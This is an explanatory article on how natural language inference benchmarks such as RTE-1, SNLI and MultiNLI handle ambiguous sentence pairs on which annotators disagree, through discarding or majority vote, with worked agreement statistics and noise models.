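# Ambiguous examples in natural language inference benchmarks: why they are removed, and how scores change when they are kept

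## Sentence pairs, labels and the sources of disagreement

Natural language inference (NLI), also known in older work as recognising textual entailment (RTE), is the task of deciding what one short text, the premise, implies about another, the hypothesis, assuming the premise is true. Researchers use it to test how well computer systems understand sentences. NLI models are also part of larger systems, such as fact-checking tools that compare a claim with the evidence for it.

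An NLI benchmark is a fixed collection of sentence pairs used to test models, and most benchmarks give each pair exactly one label. The people who label the pairs often disagree, sometimes because a sentence has two plausible readings that call for different labels. Benchmark makers have mostly removed such pairs or used the majority label, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it handles ambiguous language.

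### Three labels and one gold label

The standard labels are entailment (E) for a hypothesis that is true given the premise, neutral (N) for one that may be true, and contradiction (C) for one that is false. In an example from *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025), "John likes Mary" entails "John knows Mary" and contradicts "John doesn't know Mary". "John lives near Mary" is neutral towards "John knows Mary", because neighbours may or may not have met. Even the first of these labels can be disputed, because John can like Mary without knowing her if she is a celebrity he admires from a distance.

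The labels rest on ordinary understanding rather than formal proof. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the SNLI dataset, which was built from photo captions. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, read each caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, using only the caption and what they knew about the world. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a definitely true sentence, puppies chasing a stick as something that might be true, and pets sitting on a couch as something definitely false.

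For about a tenth of the pairs, Bowman and colleagues then asked four more workers to pick a label, which made five labels per pair, including the original author's. Any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label, the one answer the benchmark counts as correct. For the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", three people chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, so the gold label is neutral.

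Accuracy is the percentage of items on which a model's label matches the gold label. The Stanford NLP Group's page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* compares published results by accuracy. A pair with a 3-1-1 vote, like the umbrella one, counts as much toward accuracy as a pair on which all five people agreed.

### A pair with two right answers

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, an NLI dataset built around ambiguous sentences. One example pairs the premise "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" with the hypothesis "The cat was not hit by a car". When nine crowdworkers each had to choose a single label for this pair, seven chose neutral and two chose contradiction.

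Each group's label fits one meaning of "I'm afraid." The phrase can express worry, in which case the speaker does not know whether a car hit the cat, and the hypothesis is neutral. It can also be a polite way to break bad news. The speaker is then reporting that a car did hit the cat, which makes the hypothesis false.

Liu and colleagues also gave the workers two reworded premises, each of which allowed only one of these readings. When the premise began "I'm worried", all nine chose neutral. When it began "I'm sorry to share that", all nine chose contradiction. Carelessness is a poor explanation for the original split, since careless workers should have split on the reworded versions too. (Not every disputed pair comes apart this cleanly.)

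A majority vote turns the seven-to-two split into the gold label "neutral". This keeps the reading most workers chose and gives a single answer that is easy to score, but it discards the other reading, the size of the minority, and the fact that everyone agreed once the wording was clear. A model that answers "contradiction" scores zero on this item, even though that answer is correct if the speaker is breaking bad news. Answering "neutral" earns full marks whether or not the model took the second reading into account.

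Chance also affects the gold label. If each new annotator has a two-in-nine chance of choosing contradiction, a majority of a five-person panel would choose it about 8 percent of the time, and the gold label would flip with no change in the sentences.

### Four causes of disagreement

People disagree about the cat pair because of its wording, but disagreement can have other causes. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined 510 disputed pairs from MultiNLI, a large multi-genre dataset. They sorted the reasons into ten categories under three headings: uncertain sentence meaning, gaps in the guidelines, and annotator behaviour. Plain mistakes are a fourth cause of disagreement.

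Annotators can disagree because a sentence has several readings. In another example from Jiang and de Marneffe, a venue, possibly a stadium, squeezed in about forty thousand people, and the hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people". Three annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction, since forty thousand may not be many for a stadium but is a lot of people in one place.

Annotators sometimes disagree because the instructions don't say how to label a pair. One MultiNLI pair consists of two questions, "Where is art?" and "What is the place of virtue?". Annotators have to say whether the second is true, but questions are neither true nor false. Of a hundred annotators, 59 chose neutral and 40 chose contradiction.

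Annotators can disagree because they differ in background or standards. In one pair, the premise says that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds are empty, and the hypothesis repeats the figure but adds "said the report". A strict reader answers neutral because the premise mentions no report, while a relaxed reader allows the addition and answers entailment. Demographic background seems to matter less in NLI than in other tasks. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, report that traits such as gender, race and politics influence judgments of toxic language but do not consistently explain differences in NLI labels.

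Some disagreement comes from plain mistakes, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators explain every label they gave and then, at least a month later, judge all the explanations, including their own. In one example, the premise is that an unnamed "they" made little effort to convert local people to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction. One also chose entailment, but rejected that label when reviewing it later.

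An annotation error is a label that its annotator, on a second look, would withdraw or could not defend. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for cases where more than one of the labels is defensible. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that two views cannot both hold.

Researchers do not agree on where one cause ends and another begins. Jiang and de Marneffe count a vague word such as "many" as uncertainty in the sentence. Liu and colleagues excluded pairs that depended on vagueness, such as whether a man who is six feet tall is "tall", and attributed the problem to an underspecified task. Jiang and de Marneffe also describe a habit of choosing entailment when the two sentences share most of their words. They classify it as annotator behaviour, while Jayaweera and Dorr think it is more likely to be error.

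Vote counts alone cannot tell the causes apart. Three of the MultiNLI pairs that Jiang and de Marneffe discuss each drew three votes for entailment and two for neutral:

- Sir James nods when a speaker calls something absurd, and the hypothesis is that he thinks so too. The nod makes this likely without stating it, so the doubt lies in the meaning.
- A rule stops certain people from restricting a product's release date after the product is issued, and the hypothesis leaves out the "after". The guidelines do not say which moment to judge.
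- The hospital-beds pair, where annotators apply different standards, has the same vote.

Collecting more labels does not show why annotators disagree. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected a hundred labels for each of these pairs in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. The Sir James pair received 63 entailment labels, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction. Another pair, where Jiang and de Marneffe attribute the disagreement to the shared-words habit, received 68, 27 and 5. The two splits are similar, but their explanations have little in common.

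The basic statistical model in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats an annotator's tendency to give the correct label as the sum of the true label, the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable habits, and momentary noise such as tiredness. A tally of votes on one item mixes all four. Separating them requires both a record of who gave which label across many items and repeated judgments of the same item by the same person.

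Chew and colleagues had such data for 500 disputed NLI pairs, which Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotated twice. Chew and colleagues modelled the odds that a label would differ from the consensus. The standard deviation was 0.74 across items, 0.30 across annotators and 0.22 across rounds of labelling. Items mattered most, but the annotator figure is rough because there were only four annotators. "Difficulty" in this model covers both ambiguous items and merely hard ones.

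Annotators can differ even when they all choose the same label. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, collected an explanation with every label and found that annotators can keep the same label while changing their reason for it. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) knew of no established method for separating disagreement caused by ambiguous text from disagreement caused by the guidelines or the annotators.

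### Measuring disagreement: kappa and entropy

Papers on this topic often use kappa, which measures how well annotators agree across a set of items, and entropy, which measures how evenly the votes on a single item are spread.

Raw percentages of agreement mislead because people agree by luck. Two annotators who choose at random between two labels will match half the time, and with three labels a third of the time. Kappa corrects for this. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the formula that its main variants share:

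κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 85 percent of items and chance alone would give 50 percent, then κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7. The annotators achieved 70 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

Chance agreement also rises when one label dominates. Artstein and Poesio repeat an example in which 95 percent of items fall into one category and 5 percent into the other. Two annotators who assign labels at random in those proportions would agree 90.5 percent of the time, so an observed agreement of 90 percent is slightly worse than chance and gives a negative kappa.

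With more than two annotators, the usual method is to compare every pair of judgments on an item. The nine votes on the cat example make 36 pairs, of which 22, or 61 percent, agree (21 pairs among the seven neutral votes and one between the two contradiction votes). Averaging these percentages over all items gives the observed agreement used to calculate Fleiss's kappa.

A high kappa does not prove that the labels are right, since annotators can share a prejudice. Artstein and Poesio conclude that when kappa is low, either some annotators are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the data. The second explanation fits the cat pair better, because the scheme allowed only one label for a sentence that supported two.

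Entropy works on the label distribution, meaning the share of annotators who chose each label. Nie and colleagues use the standard formula, here with the logarithm to base 2, which gives a result in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the labels, and p is each label's share of the votes. If ten annotators all choose neutral, that label's share is 1 and the entropy is 0. If five choose neutral and five choose contradiction, each share is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. The cat pair, with votes split seven to two, has an entropy of 0.76 bits. The maximum for three labels is about 1.58 bits, when the votes divide equally.

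The logarithm base matters when comparing published figures, because the cat example's entropy of 0.76 would be 0.53 with natural logarithms. Entropy also does not depend on which labels received the votes, so seven votes for entailment and two for neutral would give the same 0.76.

### What a benchmark maker can do with a disputed pair

Plank divides methods into those that resolve variation and those that embrace it. Most test sets handle variation in one of four ways, and each records the cat pair differently.

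| Option | What the benchmark stores | What a model must give to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the pair | Nothing | The pair has no effect on the score |
| Take the majority | Neutral | Neutral |
| Keep the label distribution | 78% neutral, 22% contradiction | Probabilities close to those shares |
| Record a label set | {N, C} | Both labels and no others |

A label set can come from annotators' votes or from the possible readings of a sentence. Jiang and de Marneffe used votes. For pairs with a hundred annotations and no clear majority, they included every label that had at least 20. Under a 20 percent rule, the label set for the cat example would narrowly include contradiction, which got two of nine votes. Liu and colleagues instead had people with linguistic training write out the plausible readings of a sentence and label each one, so a reading's label could enter the set however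 few annotators had thought of that reading.

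## The 2005 entailment challenge and the argument for discarding disputed pairs

The organisers of the first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge (RTE-1) discarded disputed pairs for a practical reason. They ran the challenge in 2005 for PASCAL, a European research network, and 17 research groups took part. Other researchers later gave a theoretical argument for discarding such pairs, using a mathematical model of how annotators behave when an item is hard.

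### How the organisers built and filtered the test

Search engines, question-answering systems and summarisers all need to work out whether one text implies another. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) describes an attempt to test that ability separately from any one application. Annotators collected pairs of short texts, mostly news, in seven settings modelled on such applications. For question answering, an annotator took a passage returned by an existing system as the premise, and turned the question and its proposed answer into a statement that served as the hypothesis. A pair was labelled True if the premise entailed the hypothesis and False if it did not, so neutral and contradictory pairs received the same label.

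The organisers defined a premise T as entailing a hypothesis H if, typically, "a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". The reader may use common background knowledge, such as that companies have chief executives, but not specialised facts, such as what Yahoo paid for the company Overture. An earlier definition, in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), omitted "most likely" and referred only to what people would typically infer from the meaning of T.

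The phrase "most likely" allows conclusions that are probable but not certain. One premise mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Juan Jesús Posadas Ocampo, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The organisers labelled the pair True because the context seems to imply that he died that year, though they concede that he could in theory have been wounded in 1993 and died the following year.

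A standard like this needs a cut-off, but the organisers did not set one. They told annotators to avoid vague examples, where the inference had some probability but not a clearly high one. This was the first of three filters, and nobody knows how many pairs it removed because the annotators did not record them.

The second filter removed pairs with conflicting labels. The annotator who created a pair labelled it, and then a second judge labelled it without seeing the original context. The two agreed on roughly 80 percent of pairs, and the organisers discarded the rest. True and False were about equally common, so chance alone would give 50 percent agreement, and kappa was (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

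Finally, one organiser looked quickly through the remaining pairs and removed those that might seem controversial, another 13 percent of the original collection. About a third of the pairs had now been removed, leaving 567 for development and 800 for testing. The annotators must therefore have created about 2,000 pairs, of which about 400 were removed for disagreement and about 265 in the organiser's review.

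Dagan and colleagues say they wanted "non-controversial judgments, which will be addressed consensually by different groups". That aim is sensible for a shared competition, where a team should not lose points because it reads a sentence differently from the organisers. Three participating teams checked parts of the data themselves. One checked the whole test set and agreed with 95 percent of the gold labels. Another checked about a third of the test set and agreed with 96 percent, and the last checked about an eighth of the development set and agreed with 91 percent.

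The filters worked, then, but these figures do not measure how often people agree about entailment in general, because the teams saw the pairs only after a third had been removed. The two original judges, who saw the pairs before that, agreed on 80 percent. The organisers also did not sort the discarded pairs by cause, so pairs that were judged carelessly were removed along with pairs that could really be read two ways.

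Having only two labels also hid some ambiguity. In the cat pair, the hypothesis is neutral on one reading of "I'm afraid" and a contradiction on the other. Both would be False in RTE-1, so two judges with different readings would have agreed on the label, and the pair would have stayed in the test.

The gold labels included no measure of confidence, although systems could attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer. Systems earned a higher secondary score when their most confident answers were correct.

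The filtering continued in later rounds. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) reports that three annotators judged each pair. On average, two annotators agreed on 87.8 percent of the pairs they shared, with a kappa of 0.75. Agreement was higher than in RTE-1, but disagreement still removed 19.2 percent of the pairs, since three people now had to agree instead of two. The organisers then dropped 9.4 percent of the remainder because those pairs seemed controversial, too difficult or too similar to others. Together, the two steps removed about 27 percent of the pairs. A difficult pair is not necessarily controversial, because it can have one right answer that few people find.

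Giampiccolo and colleagues also report that annotators usually disagreed when the hypothesis was more specific than the premise, either because it added information or because it stated as fact something the premise gave as a personal opinion. Annotators split on pairs with added information even though the rules required the premise to support the whole hypothesis. RTE-1 has a pair similar to the opinion case. Its premise reports a government claim that two out of three Americans are fat, and its hypothesis states this as fact. The gold label is True, although Dagan and colleagues list the pair among those where the entailment is not certain.

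### What should count as an inference

The RTE-1 organisers described their definition of entailment as immature and expected it to change. The 2005 workshop included a panel called "What constitutes textual entailment?", and the argument continued in print. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski summarise the two sides in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*.

Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) asked for a more precise task, with limits on how much world knowledge an annotator may use and separate labels for different kinds of inference. For example, they wanted to distinguish entailment from implicature, which is something a speaker suggests without literally stating it. "Some of the guests left" suggests that not all of them did, but the sentence would still be true if everyone had gone.

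Manning (2006) replied that the task should feel natural to people with no training. On this view, systems should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures, and researchers should not decide in advance which inferences are allowed. Both sides did agree that "inference" was a better name for the task than "entailment".

Each position implies a different treatment of disputed pairs. If Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch are right, a dispute often arises because one label covers two kinds of inference. One annotator might mark the guests pair as entailed while another refuses, and a separate label for implicature would let them agree. Discarding the pair would then be a stopgap, and the remedy would be to improve the categories and relabel it. Better categories help when annotators read a sentence the same way but disagree about how strongly it supports the hypothesis. They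 help less with the cat pair, because annotators have to choose a reading before they can apply any category.

In Manning's view, systems should model untrained judgments, and no rules exist for overruling either side when people disagree. The disagreement is itself a fact about how people understand the sentence. Discarding the disputed pair is therefore hard to justify except as a convenience, and a majority vote treats the minority's natural inference as a mistake.

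The RTE-1 organisers used a definition close to Manning's and discarded many of the pairs that people naturally judge differently. Taken literally, their definition would have made an evenly split pair False, because an inference isn't "typical" when half of the readers reject it. Discarding such pairs avoided having to label them False.

Researchers never formally settled the dispute, but Pavlick and Kwiatkowski see a clear drift towards Manning's side in the large datasets that followed, which gave annotators light instructions. Kalouli, Hu and colleagues later tried more precise instructions in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (2023), when they re-annotated SICK, a corpus of 9,927 pairs derived from picture captions. Rule-based inference systems labelled large parts of the corpus. The researchers wrote detailed guidelines for labelling the rest by hand, but could not give every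 pair a single label. They concluded that clear guidelines are possible but that no amount of detail removes every disagreement.

Many of the disputes Kalouli and colleagues found were between logic and common sense. For example, annotators could disagree about whether a woman who is cutting a tomato is slicing it. A logician would answer neutral, because she could be cutting it into squares. Most people would probably say yes, though some would still choose neutral on common-sense grounds. The project recorded the strictly logical answer as one label and the common-sense answer as a range of possible labels. A precise scheme can therefore separate some disputes into two clear questions, but one of them may still have no single answer.

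### Easy items, hard items and coin flips

Filtering by agreement assumes that the surviving labels are sound. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman worked out how far that assumption holds in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009). Researchers at the time usually kept a whole dataset if its kappa was above about 0.67, settling disputed items by expert ruling, discussion or majority vote, and discarded the dataset if kappa was lower. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite RTE-1 as one of the few projects that removed only the disputed items, and they recommend doing the same while also estimating how many unreliable labels remain.

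Their model divides items into easy and hard. All annotators give an easy item the same label. On a hard item, each annotator independently picks a label by flipping a coin. Every disagreement must then come from a hard item, but some hard items will look easy because the coin flips happen to match.

With two labels and a fair coin, the probability p that all k annotators match on a hard item is the chance of all heads plus the chance of all tails:

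p = (1/2)^k + (1/2)^k = (1/2)^(k−1)

For two annotators, p is 1/2. Now suppose there are n items and the annotators disagree on d of them. The true number of hard items, h, is unknown, but it is at least d. If there are h hard items, the probability of seeing exactly d disagreements is

P(d | h) = C(h, d) · (1 − p)^d · p^(h−d)

where C(h, d) is the number of ways to choose which d of the h items end in disagreement. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman treat every value of h as equally likely beforehand and use Bayes' rule to get the probability of each h given the observed d. They then find the smallest number t for which the chance of there being more than t hard items is below 5 percent. The noise level γ (gamma) is the share of hard items among the agreed ones in this near-worst case:

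γ = (t − d) / (n − d)

In their main example, two annotators label 1,000 items and agree on 900, with both labels equally common. Kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which most researchers would accept as good. But annotators who guess as if flipping fair coins match as often as they differ, so 100 disagreements suggest about 100 chance matches as well. At the 95 percent limit, up to 125 of the 900 agreed items are chance matches, which they give as 13.8 percent. Lowering that figure to 5 percent with two annotators would require no more than 33 disagreements in the 1,000 items and a kappa of 0.93.

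The model also gives kappa a concrete meaning. Let E be the share of easy items and q the chance that two annotators match on a hard one. The expected agreement is E + (1 − E)q. If chance agreement across the dataset is also q, the kappa formula gives

κ = (E + (1 − E)q − q) / (1 − q) = E(1 − q) / (1 − q) = E

Kappa thus estimates the share of easy items. The estimate works well when the labels are evenly balanced and less well when one label dominates. A kappa of 0.8 means that about one item in five is hard, and a researcher who keeps the whole dataset tests systems on these hard items too.

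RTE-1 allows a rough check. Its kappa of 0.6 implies that 40 percent of the original pairs were hard. Annotators would have disagreed on half of those, leaving the other half, 20 percent of the original pairs, hidden among the agreed pairs. The organiser's review then removed another 13 percent of the original pairs, leaving 67 percent. If every pair removed in the review was a hidden hard one, hard pairs amounting to 7 percent of the original set remained, or about a tenth of the test set. A new annotator who flipped a coin on those would miss half of them and agree with the gold labels about 95 percent of the time, which matches the agreement rate of the team that labelled the whole test set.

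If the review had removed pairs at random, a quarter of the remaining pairs would have been hard, and the new annotator would have agreed on only about 87.5 percent. All three outside teams agreed on more than that, so the organiser's review, though quick, seems to have removed hard pairs more often than chance would. The comparison is only rough, because ordinary mistakes by the outside teams would also lower agreement, and hard pairs with uneven votes would raise it.

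### Luck in comparing two systems

Chance matches can make one system look better than another. Suppose two systems do equally well on easy items and guess on the hard ones. On each hard item, there is a 1/4 chance that only the first system matches the gold label, a 1/4 chance that only the second does, and a 1/2 chance that both match or both miss. Each hard item therefore changes the difference in their scores by +1, −1 or 0, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/2. Over R hard items, the standard deviation of the difference is √(R/2), which is about 7.9 for 125 items.

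Beigman Klebanov and Beigman then use Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, to show that the difference falls within 4.5 standard deviations at least 95 percent of the time. Here, 4.5 standard deviations equal 35 correct answers, or 3.9 percent of the 900 items, so one system could lead another by that much through luck alone.

The bound is generous. They note that a normal approximation, which allows only about two standard deviations, is suitable when there are many hard items. With 125 hard items, it gives about 16 answers, or 1.8 percent. This is probably the better figure for the example, and it is still large enough to account for many published improvements. The calculation also assumes that the systems guess independently. Two systems trained on the same data may well guess alike, which would make the gap due to luck smaller.

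Adding annotators reduces the problem quickly, because each extra one halves the chance that all of them agree on a hard item. With 800 easy and 200 hard items, the expected results are as follows.

| Annotators who must all agree | Chance of a match on a hard item | Expected chance matches | Share of agreed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 100 | 11% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 50 | 6% |
| 5 | 1/16 | 12.5 | 1.5% |

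These figures are averages. With three annotators, the 95 percent limit in Beigman Klebanov and Beigman is 7.7 percent, a little over half the limit for two annotators.

With five annotators, even a dataset with a poor kappa can contain a usable subset. In another of their examples, five people label 1,000 items and agree unanimously on 660. Kappa is most likely about 0.64, and under the usual rule the researcher would discard the whole dataset. But the 660 agreed items contain less than 5 percent noise at the 95 percent limit, so the researcher can keep them and discard only the other 340. That is slightly more than a third of the data, about the same share as the RTE-1 organisers removed.

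Beigman Klebanov and Beigman think researchers should still use these items to develop linguistic theory, because hard cases are where a theory may be in trouble. They argue that the items are unsuitable for testing because their correct label "cannot be determined under the current theory", which makes any comparison that depends on those labels unfair. If the theory improves enough to handle some of them, researchers can add those items to the test. They contrast these items with medical cases, where even a patient who is very hard to diagnose presumably has some true condition.

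Beigman Klebanov and Beigman supported the coin-flip idea with their own work on metaphor, in which annotators withdrew some of their labels when asked to revisit them after four to eight weeks. They call the model a simplification, since there may be several degrees of hardness and people also make mistakes on easy items.

### Bowman and Dahl's later defence

By 2021 the leading models had matched or passed human scores on popular language benchmarks while still failing simple test cases. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, blamed the benchmarks, partly because of their labels. (Bowman had earlier led the work on SNLI.) They describe three ways in which labelling fails:

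- An annotator carelessly gives an item the wrong label.
- The guidelines are too unclear to determine a correct label.
- Annotators interpret the text differently, each of them reasonably, and the scoring method has no way to recognise more than one answer.

For this last case, they ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued that a burrito is a sandwich.

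Careless labels and unclear guidelines make a test worse. Less obviously, legitimate disagreement lets a model outscore people without understanding more than they do. A person taking the test reports their own reading, while a model trained on thousands of labelled examples can learn which answer annotators usually give and choose it.

Suppose everyone agrees on 80 percent of a test's items and people split 60 to 40 on the rest. A typical person matches the majority label on all of the agreed items and 60 percent of the others, for a score of 92 percent. A model that always picks the majority label scores 100 percent, and its eight-point lead comes entirely from predicting the majority on the disputed items. This is a different worry from the one in the coin-flip model, where the votes are evenly random and don't lean in a direction that a model could learn.

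Bowman and Dahl think benchmark builders can largely deal with careless errors by collecting several labels per item, and with unclear guidelines by planning and running pilot studies. They say how to handle legitimate disagreement depends on what the benchmark is for. The simplest approach is to find the ambiguous items during validation and discard them, as if they were errors.

They argue that a test can discard disputed pairs and still address ambiguity through items that have a clear answer. A multiple-choice question can offer one debatable answer among others that are plainly wrong, and any sound model should pick the debatable one. This is harder to arrange in NLI, where the three labels are fixed and the test writer cannot supply worse alternatives. Even where it works, a model can choose the debatable answer without detecting what makes it debatable.

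They also allow for keeping ambiguous items without assigning each one a single correct label. A benchmark can ask models to predict the distribution of labels from trustworthy annotators, or it can accept any of several answers those annotators support. Both approaches need more labels per item. They estimate that labeling 500,000 NLI examples ten times each would cost over $1 million, even at an optimistic 45 seconds per label.

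Bowman and Dahl's qualified defence of discarding disputed pairs conflicts with another of their requirements. They want a test set to reflect the full range of linguistic variation in its domain and to cover every language-related behaviour the task calls for. Recognising a second reading is surely one of those behaviours. Deleting ambiguous sentences makes the labels more reliable but the test less complete, and a high score on the remaining examples cannot make up for the lost coverage.

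### Are the votes really random?

The strict argument for leaving hard items out of a test assumes that these items have no determinate answer and that people's votes on them are random. If both are true, discarding them does little harm beyond shrinking the test, because any gold label would be arbitrary and scoring systems against it would only add noise to the results.

Votes alone cannot settle whether an item has a determinate answer, because that depends partly on what counts as an answer on the test. The cat pair has a definite set of correct labels, neutral and contradiction, rather than a single one. Liu and colleagues got unanimous votes for each label once they had reworded the premise to fix the reading. The pair can be scored fairly if the test requires the whole set, but not if it allows only one label. The phrase "under the current theory" allows for this, because a better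 account of ambiguity could turn some hard items into ordinary ones.

Randomness, on the other hand, can be measured. In the model, each annotator has one coin and flips it to label every hard item. The split of labels should then vary between hard items only by chance, and a pair that splits 80 to 20 in one group of annotators should move back towards the usual split in the next group. A person who labels the same hard item twice should often change their answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected more judgments from new annotators and found that disagreements often persisted.

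The 2009 article also contains contrary evidence. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman discuss a study in which a classifier trained on one annotator's labels agreed much better with that annotator's other labels than with another annotator's. They take this as a sign that hard cases form patterns a classifier can learn. A classifier cannot learn the outcome of a coin flip, so if one person's choices on hard items are predictable, they reflect something about the text and the reader, and it is wrong to model them as noise.

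Filtering by agreement also works best on evenly split pairs, and it lets through more of those where a minority holds a second, defensible reading. Suppose that a test uses all three labels and that each annotator independently has a seven-in-nine chance of calling the cat pair neutral and a two-in-nine chance of calling it a contradiction. Two annotators would agree (7/9)² + (2/9)², or 65 percent, of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two labels were equally likely. Five would be unanimous about 28 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent. The pair would then enter the test as an apparently easy item, almost always labeled neutral.

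Discarding disputed pairs is still reasonable for a test that allows one label per item, because marking a defensible answer wrong is unfair whether or not the votes are random. But if the votes are stable, the discarded pairs hold information that a different kind of test could use, and the argument for leaving them out of all testing fails. The RTE-1 judgments could not have shown whether the votes were stable, because with two votes per pair, a disagreement looks the same whether the wider population would split evenly or four to one.

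## SNLI and MultiNLI: disagreement settled by majority vote

The RTE organisers removed disputed pairs after annotators had read them. In SNLI, released ten years later, Bowman and colleagues tried to produce pairs that people would not dispute. When annotators still disagreed, they used the majority label, and dropped only about 2 percent of the checked pairs. SNLI has 570,152 pairs, compared with 1,367 in RTE-1. MultiNLI copied most of SNLI's method.

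### One photo, one event

Bowman and colleagues blamed much of the unreliability of earlier datasets on annotators having to decide for themselves whether the two sentences described the same event. Their example pairs "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" with "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". Each sentence is clear on its own, but the pair is a contradiction if both describe the same sinking and neutral if they describe different ones.

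The same doubt arises with references to people and places. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" if "the city" refers to New York, but the pair is neutral if it could refer to another city.

A benchmark could have annotators either always or never assume that both sentences in a pair describe the same event, but both rules have odd results. If annotators never assume this, contradictions almost disappear, because only sweeping claims can conflict. If they always assume it, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", since a single event cannot be both.

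SNLI follows the second rule but has both sentences describe the same photo. The premise is almost always a caption from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for 30,000 images, and the worker writes alternative captions for the same image. If the premise mentions a dog lying in the grass, the worker can assume it is the main dog in the photo, and probably the only one, and write a false caption about it. Workers never see the photo, so the label has to follow from the text alone. Bowman and colleagues concede in a footnote that using the same photo greatly reduces the problem but does not remove it.

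Each worker wrote one hypothesis per label, which kept the three labels balanced and gave every pair an intended answer from the start. A worker asked for a definitely false caption will usually write something plainly false, so the method probably yields fewer borderline pairs than ordinary text would.

Some of the resulting labels look strange if the reader doesn't assume that both sentences describe the same photo. In one pair, the premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five annotators chose contradiction, which is right for a single photo. A reader who saw the two sentences in different news stories would assume they were unrelated.

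### Five votes per pair

The five-vote check described earlier covered 56,951 SNLI pairs. Bowman and colleagues found and deleted some random guessing in an early batch, then used only about 30 trusted workers. Pairs where no label won three votes got a "-" instead of a gold label. They are still in the published files, but Bowman and colleagues left them out of training and evaluation.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used nearly the same procedure for MultiNLI. The premises of its 433,000 pairs come from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government reports and fiction. There was no photo this time, so workers wrote sentences about "the situation or event in the line". The researchers also labelled 1 percent of the validation pairs themselves and paid workers a one-dollar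 bonus each time their labels matched. They meant the bonus to encourage careful work, but it also rewards workers for guessing what the researchers would say.

Agreement was almost identical in the two datasets. The second row of the table follows by subtraction from the published figures.

| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All five votes agree | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Gold label, with at least one dissenting vote | 39.7% | 40.0% |
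| No gold label ("-") | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Individual labels that match the gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Gold label differs from the author's label | 6.8% | 5.6% |

Kappa for SNLI was 0.70 overall, with 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Bowman and colleagues thought the disagreement probably reflected both the uncertainty of everyday inference and the limits of crowdsourcing, but they called the overall agreement extremely high.

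About 40 percent of validated pairs (second row) had a dissenting vote but kept a single label, about twenty times the share that was dropped. The RTE organisers' rule, which required every judge to agree, would have removed all of these pairs. In one MultiNLI example, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". One of the four checkers chose entailment and the other three chose neutral, so the benchmark counts only neutral as correct.

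The match rate gives a rough idea of how deep the splits were. If the 89.0 percent for SNLI leaves out pairs without a gold label, then about a quarter of all validated pairs had one dissenter and about 14 percent had two. In that last group, one changed vote could have removed the majority. (Nie and colleagues later collected their hundred labels on pairs of this kind.)

The "-" rule also misses the simplest kind of ambiguous pair, one with two readings. Five votes across three labels produce no majority only if they split 2-2-1, so every "-" pair has at least one vote for each label. A pair with two readings will often get votes for just two labels, and one of them must then have at least three of the five votes. The cat pair would have kept a gold label whenever annotators chose only neutral or contradiction.

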